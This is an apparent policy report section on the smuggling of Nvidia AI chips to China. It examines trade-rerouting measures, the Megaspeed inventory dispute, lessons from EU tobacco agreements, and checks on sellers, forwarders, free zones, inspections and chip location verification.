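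### How much of Vietnam's trade was rerouted

Records of individual firms can clear up some of this confusion, as a study of Vietnam shows. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, Vietnam imported more from China and exported more to the United States, and many people suspected that Chinese goods were simply being relabeled there. Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues tested this in *Exports in Disguise* (2025), using records of individual shipments and a survey of Vietnamese firms.

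For each narrow category of product p and each quarter t, let m be Vietnam's imports from China and x its exports to the United States. The share that could have been rerouted is:

Lₚₜ = min(mₚₜ, xₚₜ) / xₚₜ

The formula takes the minimum because Vietnam can't pass on more Chinese goods than it imported, or more than it sold to the United States. If Vietnam bought $30 million of routers from China and sold $100 million of routers to the United States, L is 30%.

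Iyoha and colleagues calculated the measure three times, comparing imports and exports for the whole country, then for each province, and then for each firm. These are the results for 2021.

| Imports and exports matched within | Share of exports to the US that looks rerouted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The same product | 16.5% | $15.9 billion |
| The same product and province | 6.5% | $6.3 billion |
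| The same product and firm | 1.7% | $1.6 billion |

The product measure overstates rerouting because it matches unrelated imports and exports. Suppose a shop chain in Hanoi imports the $30 million of Chinese routers and sells them to Vietnamese households, while a factory near Ho Chi Minh City makes all $100 million of the exported ones. No routers have been rerouted, so the firm measure is correctly zero, but the product measure is still 30%.

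Now suppose the importer sells the Chinese routers to a trading company next door, which ships them to Los Angeles. All $30 million is rerouted, but the firm measure is again zero because no single firm both imported and exported the routers. Iyoha and colleagues therefore treat this measure as a lower bound. All three versions can miss goods that arrive in March and leave in April, because they match imports and exports within a quarter.

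The response to the tariffs is further evidence that the product measure picks up a lot of ordinary trade. The average tariff increase raised that measure by 5.9 percentage points, or 47% of its 2018 level, so it was already about 12.5% in 2018, when the trade war began. Most of the overlap between what Vietnam bought from China and what it sold to America existed before the new tariffs gave anyone much reason to reroute goods. The firm measure rose by only 0.22 percentage points, or about 16%.

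Iyoha and colleagues warn that earlier studies based on national trade data, including the study of Chinese tariffs and Hong Kong, may have exaggerated rerouting. The warning applies less to the Hong Kong study because Hong Kong records re-exports separately from exports of locally made goods.

For chips, the two errors would probably be larger. Malaysia imports AI servers for its own data centres and also exports computers, so the product measure would count much legitimate trade as possible diversion. The firm measure would miss schemes like the one prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case if customs records name the exporter as the logistics firm that repacked the servers rather than the company that bought them. Neither measure works if the goods are recorded as servers when they arrive and as electric components when they leave.

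### Shipments that name the chip

Some investigators search shipping records for the names of restricted chips instead of using statistics. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. One trail ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan and Vietnam to a company in Suzhou.

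In a larger search, C4ADS found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS also found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

The 50 shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, about 2.6 per cent of the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in the Super Micro case. At $35,000 a chip, $13.4 million would buy fewer than 400 chips, less than 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's count.

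C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the records mention explicitly. Senders who write "H100" on a customs form either don't understand the rules or don't expect anyone to check, so the search misses more careful smugglers. It can therefore show that a route through India exists, which none of the nine prosecutions has done, but not whether that route carries 1% or 20% of smuggled chips. It also can't test whether smugglers hide chips under ordinary descriptions, because it finds only chips that senders described accurately.

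### Megaspeed's missing chips

The dispute about Megaspeed affects the estimates more than any other. At a 25% detection rate, the total is about 435,000 H100-equivalents if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did.

The dispute began with a gap between customs data and Nvidia's own count. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia indicate that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, according to Thairath Online. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites in late 2025, at the US government's request, it catalogued servers and racks containing about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, more than the 40,000 or so licensed H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China since December 2025.

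Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. Nvidia's account has changed several times. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but gave no number. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang has said the company "counted every one".

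Some of this may be true. An import record registers a chip when it crosses the border, which can be months before anyone installs it. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's investigation, reports that Malaysian records list at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell product, among Megaspeed's imports in November 2025 alone. If the 136,000 includes those GB300s and Nvidia's inspectors came before the chips were unpacked, the unexplained gap falls to about 32,500.

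Other findings in the same investigation make Nvidia's count harder to trust. Nvidia gave Washington the names of eight data centre operators whose sites it had supposedly checked, but two of them denied holding any of Megaspeed's machines, and Nvidia would not discuss the discrepancy. Bloomberg also found that the figure Nvidia gave US officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia checked the warehouses against a list with the same omission, it could have found every chip on the list and still missed 50,000. That would reconcile Huang's statement with the customs data, but nobody has shown that it happened.

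The November imports also seem hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that it cut Megaspeed off completely in June 2025 and has since sent it only spare parts, with the Commerce Department's permission. The GB300s were worth about $787 million, far more than spare parts would likely be worth. They may have come from a server maker that already had them, or under an older order. Yet Nvidia also told Bloomberg that November that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no.

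US officials were also suspicious because Megaspeed was importing more chips than its known data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Comparing imports with data-centre capacity doesn't depend on anybody's inventory. At 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, and a building with that much power is difficult to fake. But too little power shows only that the chips are not running there. They could be in storage, or another operator could have bought them.

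Even a complete count would not settle whether Megaspeed counted as Chinese under the export rules. Grunewald describes Megaspeed as renting chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally lawful at the time, but only if Megaspeed itself passed the headquarters test. The company grew out of the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming group, which sold the subsidiary to a firm in the British Virgin Islands. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. If a court decided that the real parent was Chinese, sellers would have needed a licence for every chip, including the 86,000 that Nvidia found.

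Several governments have investigated Megaspeed. Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were looking into suspected breaches of domestic law, Cherney reported for Reuters, but they later found insufficient evidence against the company. The US inquiry continues. According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said on 16 November 2026 that Commerce had begun the inquiry in 2024. Commerce had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and sent agents to Megaspeed the next month, after which the Justice Department had taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Nvidia's board has opened its own investigation after Huang admitted to an affair, reportedly with a Megaspeed executive.

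Malaysia, where many of the chips arrived, says it is working with Singapore and the United States to curb smuggling. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, also reports bankers' estimates that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres have stalled. American agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, before the GB300s arrived and Nvidia took its inventory, so their visit could not settle the dispute over the count.

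## Which checks on sellers carry over from wholesale trade

If every seller in the chain had recorded who would run the chips and where, nobody would have to reconstruct Megaspeed's purchases from Malaysian customs records. European governments wanted similar records from cigarette makers twenty years ago, when smugglers were obtaining genuine cigarettes in bulk and selling them untaxed in the EU.

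### The tobacco agreements

From 2000 the European Commission and ten member states sued several cigarette makers in American courts over smuggling and money laundering. Philip Morris International settled in July 2004 with a twelve-year agreement. The European Commission (2004) presented the agreement as an efficient system for fighting smuggling and counterfeiting.

Under the European Commission's *Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement and General Release* (2004), the cigarette company admitted no liability but had to investigate large distributors (those buying more than 25 million cigarettes a year directly from it) before dealing with them. It also had to vet the warehouses, shippers and freight forwarders it hired, keep track of which contractors it had approved or blocked, and limit supply to what the intended market could plausibly consume.

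The company also had to pay whenever a find of smuggled cigarettes included more than 50,000 of its own, not counting counterfeits, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU assessing PMI anti-illegal trade agreement* (2015). The payment equalled the taxes evaded on those cigarettes. Three other manufacturers later signed similar agreements, and together the four companies sold more than 80% of the EU's legal cigarettes.

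According to the European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016), the volume of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes that member states seized fell by around 85% between 2006 and 2014, but the Commission's staff could not show that the agreement caused the fall. Bulk smuggling of the company's brands had already dropped sharply before 2004, according to the agreement's preamble, so the lawsuits may have contributed to the decline.

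The total supply of illicit cigarettes stayed about the same. Smugglers switched to "cheap whites", which are cigarettes without a well-known brand, made outside the EU by various manufacturers. The staff also found that the company's obligations typically extended only to its first customer, and that the Commission had put too little money and too few people into auditing the company's compliance.

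Critics thought the penalties were too small. By February 2016 Philip Morris had paid €68.2 million for seizures. It also owed fixed annual payments totalling about $1 billion over the twelve years, regardless of how many smuggled cigarettes customs officers found. Less than a tenth of the money therefore depended on how well the company controlled its supply. Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues called the seizure payments "paltry" in *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* (2015). They concluded, from the little public information available, that the agreements had largely served the companies' interests. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament attacked the Commission's "poacher-turned-gamekeeper approach". In July 2016 the Commission let the Philip Morris agreement lapse and indicated that it would not renew the other three either, according to Agence Europe's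 *Commission confirms end of agreement with Philip Morris* (2016).

### What a chip seller has to know

US export law has no equivalent of the seizure payments. A company that ships controlled chips without a required licence can face civil penalties even for an honest mistake. But if it sells chips lawfully and the buyer then diverts them, it is liable only if it had "knowledge" of what the buyer intended.

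As in the remote access rule, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a seller's deliberate efforts not to find out. A seller may normally rely on what the customer tells it, but a warning sign, or red flag, creates a duty to inquire. The sale can go ahead if the answer resolves the doubt; otherwise the seller has to drop it or take the matter to BIS.

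Suppose a freight company in Manila orders twenty AI servers and names itself as the end user. Freight companies seldom train AI models, so the server maker has to ask who will use the machines. If the freight company names a data centre, and the data centre confirms the order and has no Chinese parent company, the maker can ship. If the freight company won't say and the maker ships anyway, prosecutors can argue that the maker knew the servers were probably going somewhere else. Telling its sales staff to steer customers away from the subject doesn't protect the maker from that argument. Avellar and Grunewald give such an instruction as an example of "self-blinding".

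On 3 December 2026 Huang told senators he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That general awareness doesn't make Nvidia liable for any particular sale. Huang also said that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer it "believed" was diverting them (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), but the legal test is stricter. A seller can be aware of a high probability of diversion and still believe, or hope, that its customer is honest.

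BIS can remove the doubt by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it a licence is needed to supply a particular customer. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily in June 2025, when no such letter existed and Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee later asked the Commerce Department for a list of every such letter since January 2025.

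An Entity List entry applies to every seller, but a letter binds only the company that receives it. Nvidia's own block list doesn't legally bind anyone else. That may be how Megaspeed could import the GB300s Stanciuc describes, worth $787 million, five months after Nvidia blocked it.

### The red flags of May 2025

When the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it gave sellers guidance instead. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven red flags and seven checks. The red flags include a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022, a residential address, little or no online presence, a freight forwarder named as the final recipient, and a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the order.

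Several of the known schemes would have raised these flags. Earthmade took payments from shipping companies, ALX sent its goods to freight forwarders, and Janford was nominally an estate agency. The guidance covers domestic as well as foreign customers, so it also applies to suppliers who sell to American shell companies.

Other flags, such as a buyer having never bought AI chips before, will mostly catch honest buyers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls, and many of the data centre companies that have since bought AI chips were buying them for the first time. A seller that treated them all as suspect would have few new customers left.

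The checks themselves are familiar from wholesale trade, except for the attention to electricity.

| Check | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Search of government lists | A buyer that Washington has already named | A company too new to be on any list |
| Ownership and headquarters | A Chinese parent that appears in company registers | Owners who conceal their interest |
| Capacity to house the order | A buyer without enough power, cooling or space | A real data centre that sends some servers on |
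| Signed end-user statement | A buyer who refuses to sign | A buyer who is willing to lie |

Ownership can be hard to judge even for a customer in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia had Chinese owners. That doesn't show whether they needed a licence, because the headquarters test depends on a company's ultimate parent, which a Chinese shareholder may not be.

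The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly ordered far more servers than it could store or use, which a capacity check could have exposed. BIS recommends that sellers get a written statement of capacity from the data centre and, ideally, visit it or send an independent auditor. It also asks them to examine sites above 10 megawatts more closely. That is enough to run about 1,000 eight-chip servers, not counting the power for cooling. But people inside Super Micro allegedly helped the buyer deceive the company's compliance staff, and a check is of little use if the employee who vouches for the customer is part of the scheme.

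A signed statement doesn't stop a determined liar, but it gives prosecutors a lie to charge, as in Singapore's fraud case.

The guidance is advice, so a seller doesn't break the law just by skipping one of the checks. But the law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement*, reads BIS's announcements that month as preparation for cases that rest on awareness of a high probability. A seller that ships to a freight forwarder today will struggle to argue that it didn't know this was a warning sign.

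### From Nvidia to the last reseller

Nvidia has the most power to refuse a customer, because it decides who gets scarce chips. Grunewald finds that the decisive step in known cases often came from BIS or Nvidia rather than from the server maker's routine review. Megaspeed fits this pattern, since Nvidia blocked it a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026).

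That order of events also suggests that Nvidia acted only once the government had started asking. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in its customer checks (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*). Gioino reports that House Republicans said after interviewing Huang that he could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of chips, which few customers do, so Huang might be expected to know about those checks even though he can't know every customer file.

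Server makers deal with the buyer more directly, since they agree the order and usually know the delivery address. Their ordinary checks consist mostly of collecting information such as the customer's address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, all of which a smuggler can have ready. Avellar and Grunewald propose that in high-risk cases sellers should also identify the real owners, directors and main shareholders, and run them through software that searches company records for links to restricted buyers. They rate this moderately effective, because the software can only find links that are in its data.

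A distributor has a valuable business to protect, but it often buys for stock, before there is an end user to check. The 2025 guidance suggests asking every customer whether it will use the chips, hold them or resell them, and to whom. If a distributor is buying for stock, the end user can't be checked until it sells the servers, and the distributor then has to do the checking. In the five countries on the November 2026 list, the licence requirement now means the end user must be checked earlier.

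The last reseller usually knows the most about the end user and has the least to lose. BIS can fine resellers abroad without going to court, but a criminal case requires an arrest and usually an extradition. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* on the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would reward informants, discusses whether BIS can effectively punish firms with no presence in the United States. Nvidia may also have no leverage over these resellers. C4ADS found that a Chinese state research institute had bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor, so Nvidia had no distribution agreement to cancel.

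Sellers are harder to hold liable after the first resale. American courts can easily reach Nvidia and the server maker, but prosecutors would have to prove that they knew what a buyer three sales later was planning. The reseller may know exactly where the servers are going, but American agents may never be able to arrest him. Rewards for informants could help by giving the people who know a reason to talk. Chinese sellers use chains of middlemen partly to keep informers at a distance, but if the reward were large, each extra middleman would be another person who might report them.

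The threat of punishment also depends on the government's willingness to bring cases. In their joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice defended their record by citing seventeen defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But insiders told CBS News that other cases "died inside Commerce" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). If the insiders are right, some sellers escaped scrutiny for reasons unrelated to how well they checked their customers.

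### Whether the tobacco terms would work for chips

A cigarette maker can compare an order with the number of smokers in the destination country. Local demand does not limit orders for AI chips in the same way, because a data centre in Malaysia can serve customers anywhere, but the data centre's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. At 10 kilowatts a server, a 5-megawatt site can run at most 500 eight-chip servers. If its operator has 450 and orders 200 more, the site will lack the power to run at least 150 of them.

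That check fails if the operator buys the 450 from one server maker and the 200 from another, since neither sees the other's sales. Nvidia supplied the chips for both and could add the two purchases together, but only if the server makers told it who bought each machine. Its records don't seem good enough for this yet, given the 50,000 chips missing from its figure for Megaspeed's purchases. A volume limit would therefore need a shared record of sales to work.

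Making manufacturers pay for diverted goods would probably have little effect if they paid only for goods that were seized. If Nvidia had to pay the full factory price of about $550,000 for each B300 server seized on its way to China, and customs officers caught one diverted server in fifty, it would pay an average of $11,000 per diverted server, or 2% of the price. Still, a modest payment might affect Nvidia more than it affected tobacco companies. A smuggled cigarette could be an extra sale for its maker, but while AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can refuse a doubtful customer and sell the chips to someone else.

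The best argument for such payments may be their effect on hub governments. In the tobacco agreements, nearly all the seizure money went to the country whose officers made the seizure. If Malaysia or Singapore received $550,000 for each diverted server it stopped, it would have its own reason to enforce controls that it now regards as Washington's responsibility. Sellers would object to paying for crimes they knew nothing about, and they might refuse small customers in those countries, most of whom are honest.

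Contract terms are the easiest check to copy. BIS already recommends that customers promise to follow US export rules and pass the same obligation on to their own buyers. The threat of losing supply could deter a reseller that hopes to order again, but not a company set up for a single order. The terms would also have to bind later buyers, because a diverted server may change hands three or four times. Philip Morris's obligations typically ended with the first customer.

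Chips should be easier to control than cigarettes in one respect. When the big tobacco companies tightened their supply, smugglers could turn to cheap whites from small factories. No small factory can make a substitute for a B300, so if Nvidia's sellers refuse a smuggler, he has to find another seller of the same machine. Chinese buyers can use Huawei's chips, but those are lawful in China and selling them isn't diversion.

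### Cost, secrecy and paid auditors

Stricter checks would cost sellers money and could expose the customers' names that middlemen in hubs prefer to keep private. A distributor that tells Nvidia who its end users are gives Nvidia, or a rival distributor, a list of customers to approach. Data centre operators may also not want a supplier to know who their customers are.

Buyers outside the United States also worry that American chips come with American surveillance. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, argues that built-in enforcement and monitoring could push them towards chipmakers in Europe or Israel. The risk is real for chips with close substitutes, but prices in late 2026 show that few buyers think Nvidia's best chips have one.

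An independent auditor could check a buyer without passing its name to competitors. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a private auditor accredited by BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies and manufacturers could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. Auditors would mainly make random visits to data centres, but could use cheaper methods if BIS agreed.

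Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That is 840 a year, compared with the roughly 1,500 end-use checks that BIS makes worldwide for all controlled goods. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is about $3,000 an inspection, which seems low for a visit that may involve foreign travel, but even ten times as much would add only 0.05% to the price.

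Seventy visits a month are enough only because most AI chips are in large data centres. If the million chips were spread over 125,000 offices with one eight-chip server each, inspectors making 70 visits a month would check only 560 chips. The plan therefore suits a customer like Megaspeed much better than a reseller in Kuala Lumpur with three servers in a storeroom.

The importer would also choose and pay the auditor, and a dishonest importer would look for a lenient one. The threat of losing BIS accreditation is meant to deter auditors from being lenient, but it works only if BIS checks their work, and the European Commission did too little checking with Philip Morris. Avellar and Grunewald see a similar weakness in a narrower proposal, under which auditors would review sellers' customer checks whenever a customer bought more than a set number of chips. Sellers would have to report which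 customers had passed that number, and a seller avoiding scrutiny could leave some out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS automatically compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers that sellers left out.

Audits might also ease the complaint that the November 2026 rule favours American cloud companies. Under one version of Grunewald's proposal, an export that would otherwise need a licence could go ahead without one if an approved auditor monitored the chips. A Malaysian data centre company could then pay for inspections instead of waiting for a licence, though its American competitors would still need neither inspections nor a licence. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and six to fourteen people to run it well.

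## Which checks on goods in transit and after delivery carry over

Customer checks end when a seller agrees to ship. The server then goes through a freight forwarder, an airline, one or more customs offices and perhaps a warehouse, and people at each stage may notice something the seller missed. Governments have spent decades policing shipments of cigarettes, medicines and counterfeit watches at these stages, and most of their methods also work on servers. Chips resemble these goods less after delivery, because a running chip can reply to a signal over the internet.

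### What a forwarder sees

A freight forwarder books the transport and often files the export papers. US export law forbids anyone to forward, store or transport an item knowing that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. "Knowledge" is defined as broadly here as it is for sellers. If a customer asks a forwarder in Penang to unpack servers from their marked boxes and send them on to Hong Kong, the forwarder has to ask why, just as it would with machine tools.

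But forwarders usually know less than sellers. When a forwarder consolidates several customers' goods, the airline's master waybill typically names only the forwarder and its destination agent. The forwarder lists the real sender and recipient on a second document that it issues, the house waybill. If the recipient is another forwarder, as in the ALX case, even the house waybill may not show who the servers are for.

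Customs services ask for cargo details in advance so they can decide what to open. For air freight, US exporters generally have to file these details at least two hours before departure. The filings aren't public, but Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all see them. Officials can use them to find a new company that suddenly ships many servers, or a consignment whose weight doesn't fit its description. For example, twenty servers with eight chips each weigh about 2.6 tonnes, far more than would be expected of a box of spare parts.

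The American filing also includes an export classification number, which identifies the goods as controlled chips or servers. When someone later sends the servers from Malaysia to Hong Kong, the ordinary customs code on the new declaration also covers office servers. So customs officers in the hub have a vaguer description of the goods at the point where diversion usually happens. A hub government could add a code for AI servers, since only the first six digits of customs codes are set internationally. That would improve the statistics, but it wouldn't stop a smuggler who declares the servers as electric components.

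American officials have secretly put location trackers in a few chip shipments that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker keeps working after the paper trail ends and doesn't depend on an honest forwarder. However, officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, so trackers are better for building a criminal case than for routine checks.

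### Customs officers in free zones

Goods in a free zone are outside the host country's customs territory, but they are still physically in the country and subject to its criminal law. The host country decides whether customs officers may open them there. The revised Kyoto Convention, an international customs treaty, gives officers the right to check goods in a free zone at any time, but that right is in an annex that countries can decline.

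In October 2019 the OECD adopted a recommendation on transparency in free trade zones, asking governments to make sure their officials can carry out checks inside the zones. In an attached code of conduct, it also asked for digital records of the goods that enter and leave. For chips, the records would be more useful than the checks, because a trader can repack servers in a zone and send them out with new papers. A log of what entered and left would link the new papers to the old ones, especially if it included serial numbers.

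The OECD recommendation isn't binding and was written mainly for OECD members. The hubs that matter most for chips (Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and the UAE) are not members, so they would have to adopt it voluntarily. Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand have more reason to adopt it, because they have applied to join the OECD, which reviews applicants against its standards.

The main obstacle may be a lack of legal grounds to hold chips rather than a lack of access to them. Malaysian officers easily opened the 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, and Malaysia's 2025 permit rule gave them grounds to hold the servers. In a hub with no such law, an officer who opens a crate of correctly declared AI servers has no obvious reason to hold them. A hub's own export law therefore matters more for chips than its free-zone rules.

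One rule from the tobacco trade would be easy to copy. A World Health Organization treaty against illicit tobacco, in force since 2018, bans shipping tobacco out of a free zone in the same container as other goods. Few honest buyers need a $550,000 server packed among office computers, so a similar ban for AI servers would disrupt little legitimate trade. It would also give officers a reason to seize mixed consignments.

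### Who would report a resale

Since May 2019, every packet of cigarettes sold in the EU has had to carry a unique code. Wholesalers, up to the last firm before the shop, record the code when the packet arrives and when it leaves. For most prescription medicines, a pharmacist scans the code on the pack and marks it as used in a database, so a second pack with the same code sets off an alert. In the United States, each company that sells a medicine has to pass an electronic record to the next company.

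Servers already carry serial numbers. Advanced chips also contain a unique cryptographic key that a running chip can use to prove its identity. This is better than a printed code because nobody can copy the key onto a sticker. But no general rule requires a firm that buys a server in Singapore and sells it in Jakarta to report its serial number to anyone.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method in which employees watched a production run and followed the sealed crates to their destination. That is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips. Scanning codes would be far cheaper. EU wholesalers scan them for billions of cigarette packets a year, and there are far fewer AI servers.

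Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of chips and their owners. Nvidia and the server makers could enter the first sales. Later sales are harder to record, because the seller may be a small firm in another country. In the five countries covered by the November 2026 rule, a reseller often needs a US licence even for a domestic sale, so BIS should hear of lawful resales there. BIS has no similar way to learn that a server has changed hands in India or Taiwan. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a registry of re-exports would need help from foreign governments that may not give it.

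The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would create a narrower duty. The version introduced in May 2025 would, according to CSIS, require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips. An amendment published by the US House of Representatives (2025) that August put a duty to notify on anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export, re-export or transfer the chips. Under that wording, a reseller who had never needed a licence might not have had to report anything.

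Another option is to make the end user do what the pharmacist does. A data centre would register each chip when first switching it on, and BIS would ask about chips that nobody had registered within a few months. But a data centre may sell a server after three years, whereas a patient uses a medicine only once, so each new owner would have to register the chips again.

### How many places BIS can visit

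The usual check after delivery is a visit. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects once a year would use about 8% of the roughly 1,500 end-use checks that BIS makes.

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024 and a budget of about $191 million in 2025. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough. The request is less than a fifth of what the pass-through company in the Super Micro case spent on servers. The November rule has also given BIS a new set of licence applications. Bureaucracy Times points out that the rule doesn't show how much diversion the extra licences would prevent, compared with better enforcement of earlier rules.

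Avellar and Grunewald therefore looked for methods that would take about a year to introduce and that private auditors or exporters could mostly carry out. They rated five ways to check where chips are after delivery.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | High | Expensive, and an operator can stage equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Moderate, mostly during set-up | Fake video |
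| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate | Fake video, and the operator's staff hold the camera |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Moderate | Needs a registry and somewhere to receive the chips |
| Location check by response time | High | Low | Works only once the chip is running |

Nobody has yet used the last two to enforce export controls, so their high ratings are predictions.

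### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

On a visit, an inspector compares serial numbers on a random sample of machines with the numbers on record. The record is often the weak point, because licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over the years but not how many it should have today. The general US record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but data centres that Washington has pre-approved for chip exports have to keep them and report twice a year.

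An inspector can also count the right number of machines without realizing that they are fakes. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check visitors' and staff members' credentials, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. A running chip can also provide cryptographic proof that a replica can't.

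Video lets inspectors check a site without travelling to it. Nuclear inspectors already use fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings, and UN inspectors put remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands in Iraq. Software can now generate convincing live video, so an auditor would ask staff to do things they couldn't easily prepare for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. A camera in a Malaysian data centre still can't show servers that never reached the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq, where its concentration on declared sites contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme.

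In the third method, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A parcel can cross Asia in that time, so BIS might also require an established courier, whose records show where the parcel started.

A small number of requests can expose a large gap. If a share *f* of an operator's chips is missing, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip is about

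1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 requests give a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald argue that these requests would hardly disturb a data centre, because operators already replace broken chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

How much work the requests add depends on the operator's size. An operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway, so 60 more removals would be a modest addition. One with 10,000 chips would replace only 45, so the requests would more than double the work. For a reseller with three servers, a visit would be simpler.

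### Timing a reply

The last method has no close equivalent in wholesale trade. A server at a known location sends a short message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that this would be much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the signal can't have covered more than 200*t* kilometres, and half of that was the way back. The chip's distance from the server, *d*, is therefore at most

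*d* ≤ 100*t* kilometres

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. If the reference server is in Singapore, that rules out China, since even Hainan, China's southernmost large island, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. (Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so the strict limit is 1,500 kilometres, which makes no difference here.)

A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is within 4,000 kilometres of Singapore, so it could be in Singapore itself or as far away as Shanghai. Congestion, indirect routes and slow equipment all add delay, but none of them can make a signal travel faster than light, so it makes sense to repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply.

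The method works much better in Malaysia than in northern Vietnam, one of the places where trade might move next. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply from a chip within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. Even a chip in the same city might not reply that quickly over an ordinary network.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to a report relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A network signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from another nearby. Location verification also can't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't help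 enforce the limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

An inspector who treats slow replies as suspicious has to set the limit above the slowest honest reply. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) explain in *5G CATS* that each extra millisecond allowed adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty. They propose reducing the variation in reply times by building a 5G radio into the chip's package. In their simulations, honest replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres of uncertainty. Nobody has built such a chip, and every approved data centre would need its own 5G cell.

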